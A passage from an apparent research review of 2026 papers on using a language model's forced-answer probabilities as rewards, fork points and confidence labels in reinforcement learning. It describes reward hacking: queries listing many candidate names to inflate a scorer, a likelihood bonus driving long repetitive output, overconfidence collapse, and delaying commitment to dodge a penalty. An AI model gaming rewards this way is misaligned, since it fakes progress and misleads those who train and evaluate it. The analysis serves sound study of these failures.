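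A frozen copy always gives the same transcript the same score, so only the text can change the reward. *CIGPO* (2026) also uses a frozen copy to reward each turn in which a model reads evidence. But the score depends on the wording of the text as well as its content. For example, a search query that lists twenty possible names, including the right one, can raise the score because language models generally assign a higher probability to a name that has already appeared. The copy may also be unable to use evidence that the trained model can now use, in which case a good action gets no reward. The score measures how much a transcript helps the original model predict the answer, which is only indirect evidence of what the trained model believes.

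*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them. It subtracts a penalty when a rewrite makes the reference answer much more predictable to a third model, because a large rise in the answer's probability suggests that the rewrite has given the answer away. The frozen-model methods reward such a rise. It counts as success for a search agent, which is supposed to find text that gives the answer away.

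None of these experiments isolates the effect of which model does the scoring. Auzina and colleagues tried scoring with a lagging copy of the model. That version trained worse, but it also produced large negative changes like those that spoiled the unclipped version. Tao and colleagues compared two frozen copies only with each other, not with the model being trained. They limit their claims to short answers and consider it unclear whether the probability of one reference solution measures progress at all for a code change that spans several files.

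### Using the readout only to place forks

A safer design uses the readings to decide where to sample, without rewarding the model for them. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) does this in a form of training where the model writes four solutions to a problem, then continues each one twice from some intermediate point. A checker marks all twelve final answers. Differences between continuations show whether the step after the fork mattered, so a fork is wasted if every continuation gives the same answer.

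The method truncates each finished solution at up to 16 line breaks, appends "So the final answer is" at each one, and records the probabilities of the next token. It then forks the solution just before the step that changed this distribution most, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A misleading measurement can place a fork at an unhelpful step, but it can't increase the model's reward.

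Before training, the researchers estimated the true chance of success at up to 128 points in each solution by letting the model finish 16 times from each. They then tested how well ten points chosen by each method could reconstruct that curve. A method based on shifts in the model's answer came first in all eight combinations of model and test, though not always the forced-answer version. (Two others used internal activations.)

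The training results were more mixed. On mathematics, OLMo-3-7B averaged 23.3% with forks placed by forced answers, 20.7% with forks placed where the wording was least predictable, and 19.5% with forks at the midpoint. For Qwen3-4B, forced answers and unpredictable wording tied at 28.7%. On programming problems, midpoint forks were slightly better for Nemotron-9B, at 64.5% against 64.0%. The researchers report each run at its best checkpoint, which probably inflates every method's scores somewhat.

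In a later experiment on OLMo-3-7B, the average rose from 23.3% to 26.8% with readings of four answer tokens instead of one. The paper attributes the gain to multi-digit answers becoming distinguishable, which fits the first-token collisions described earlier. The longer readings took up only 1.6% of a training step, compared with 1.3% before.

*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly gives more samples to the partial searches that look most informative. It does this to change which attempts the model learns from most often, which is not the purpose of using forced answers to place forks.

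### Teaching a model to state its trial answer's confidence

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, used forced completions as labels for supervised training in September 2026. Their method, ConfSFT, works as follows:

1. The model solves a competition mathematics problem in its usual way.
2. As in DEER, the program interrupts the trace before each "Wait" to get a trial answer, here up to a maximum number of times.
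3. It takes the geometric mean of the trial answer's token probabilities and rounds it up to a multiple of 2%.
4. It trains the model to write that percentage after the partial trace and a fixed sentence about its confidence so far.

The training applies only to the percentage, and the labels come from the model's own probabilities, so no reference answers are needed. After training on 600 problems, four models wrote 10.3% to 19.2% fewer tokens on average across five tests of mathematics, science and programming. Average accuracy changed by less than a point in three models and rose by 1.1 points in the fourth. The trained models do not state their confidence or follow a stopping rule when they solve problems.

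The content of the labels matters. These are the changes in the number of tokens for two models when the researchers replaced the labels and left the rest of the procedure alone:

| Label | Gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-answer confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer is correct | +5.9% | −2.9% |
| Confidence labels in random order | −0.1% | +4.0% |

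The shuffled labels had the same distribution as the real ones, so practice at writing percentages can't explain the token savings. The readout must contain information about the state of the reasoning. That information may be more about whether the answer will change than about whether it is right. In 480 traces from the Nemotron model, confidence in the trial answer was more strongly related to agreement with the final answer than to correctness, and labels based on correctness saved fewer tokens.

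Hosseini and colleagues say that their score isn't a calibrated probability. ConfSFT doesn't reward the model for inflating it, because the model is trained to match the score whether it is high or low. The score can still drift, since the researchers recompute the labels from the updated model in each of up to eight rounds. After this training, stated confidence is also no longer an independent check on the forced-answer probability. The check is useful because the two come from different questions, but once a model has learned to state the forced-answer probability, agreement between them mostly shows that the training worked.

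*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats early confidence, measured in a similar way, as a warning sign. Traces in which the model commits to an answer early contain more reasoning flaws, and penalizing early confidence during reinforcement learning reduced the flaws without lowering accuracy. Such a penalty conflicts with a reward for reaching the answer quickly. It also has a loophole, because a model that knows the answer immediately could avoid the penalty by not committing until late in the trace.

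### Rewarding confidence without a reference answer

The rewards in ΔBelief-RL and Tao and colleagues' method require the right answer. Some researchers drop that requirement and reward a model for being confident in whatever it says, or for agreeing with its own most common answer. Such training can help at first. In the earlier two-answer example, an honest model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.60, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward is the probability of the answer the model samples, training pushes the favourite towards 1:

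| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of sampled answers | 52% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the favourite | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |

Accuracy improves by eight points because the model stops sampling its second most likely answer. After that, the reward produces no further improvement, and the model assigns probability 1 to answers that are wrong 40% of the time. A model that answered "0" to every question with probability 1 would also get the maximum reward.

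*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports this pattern of early success and later collapse. It attributes both to the sharpening of the model's initial distribution, so the method works to the extent that the answers the model initially favored are correct. The way training fails depends on the reward. The paper also finds that small training sets prevent the collapse and proposes brief training on the test problems themselves as a safe use of the method.

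The clearest measured case of gaming comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). The researchers trained a model on requests with constraints that a program can check. If a response met the constraints, it earned a bonus for its average token likelihood under a reference model, which was meant to keep the response natural. These are the results:

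| | Before training | With the likelihood bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Response quality score | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of two-token sequences that are distinct | 0.713 | 0.177 |

The model had learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The bonus was averaged over tokens, and each repetition added more predictable tokens to the average. Scoring with a reference model instead of the model being trained did not prevent this gaming.

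A reward for raising the probability of a reference answer rules out this particular route, because the model writes only the text before the string that the program scores. But that text can still make the string more predictable without adding evidence, for example by mentioning it. The result is therefore a reason to look for the same behaviour in step rewards, though it doesn't show that it occurs there.

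### Does the readout still work after training?

A readout that predicted success before training may stop predicting it once a model has learned to raise the readout. Repeating the original comparisons on the trained model would test this, but most of these papers don't do so. Auzina and colleagues compared their readings with the outcomes of games only before reinforcement learning. They also plotted the readings after training, and the results differed between the two model sizes. In the 4B model, the probability of the secret word rose faster over a game than it had before training. In the 1.7B model, the curve hardly changed, so it didn't reflect most of the improvement in success rate, from about 10% to 25%. The smaller model may have won more games by listing candidates, which ends a game without a gradual rise in belief.

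Two other results come closer to the test. Over 830 search attempts on BrowseComp-Plus, the sum of Tao and colleagues' step rewards had a correlation of 0.71 with a correct final answer, compared with 0.60 for plain log changes. This supports their formula, but the readings came from a frozen model, so they can't show how training affects a model's own readout. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* examined a trained model, Qwen after reinforcement learning. Pairs of continuations disagreed 55% of the time at the points with the largest shifts in the forced answer and 24% at those with the smallest. The readout could still be used to find the steps that mattered, but this model had never been rewarded for changing it.

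For a model trained on the reward itself, the test could use a fixed set of saved games and measure the probability of the secret word after "Is the secret" in each, before and after training. Suppose training raises this probability. If it also raises the probability after a phrase never used in training, and the model guesses the word more often when it plays on from the same point, the readout still measures what the model believes. If only the probability after the trained phrase rises, the model has learned something about the phrase.

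In some games, progress can be checked without consulting the model. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) define progress using the log of the belief in the true answer, as ΔBelief-RL does. They consider it infeasible to recover that belief exactly from a language model, so they look for outward signs of a stall, such as redundant questions, and remove the rest of the attempt from the training data. This improved results on five tasks by up to 30 points, which suggests that some of the benefit of step-by-step credit is available without forced completion.

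They also point out that when there is a finite list of possible answers and those remaining are equally likely, the belief in the true answer is 1 divided by the number remaining. A question that cuts 64 candidates to 16 should raise the log-probability of the true answer by 1.39, and one that eliminates none should leave it unchanged. In a number-guessing game, a program can count the remaining candidates after every turn. If a trained model's measured probability for the true answer kept rising while the count stayed the same, the model would have learned to raise the reward without learning anything about the number.
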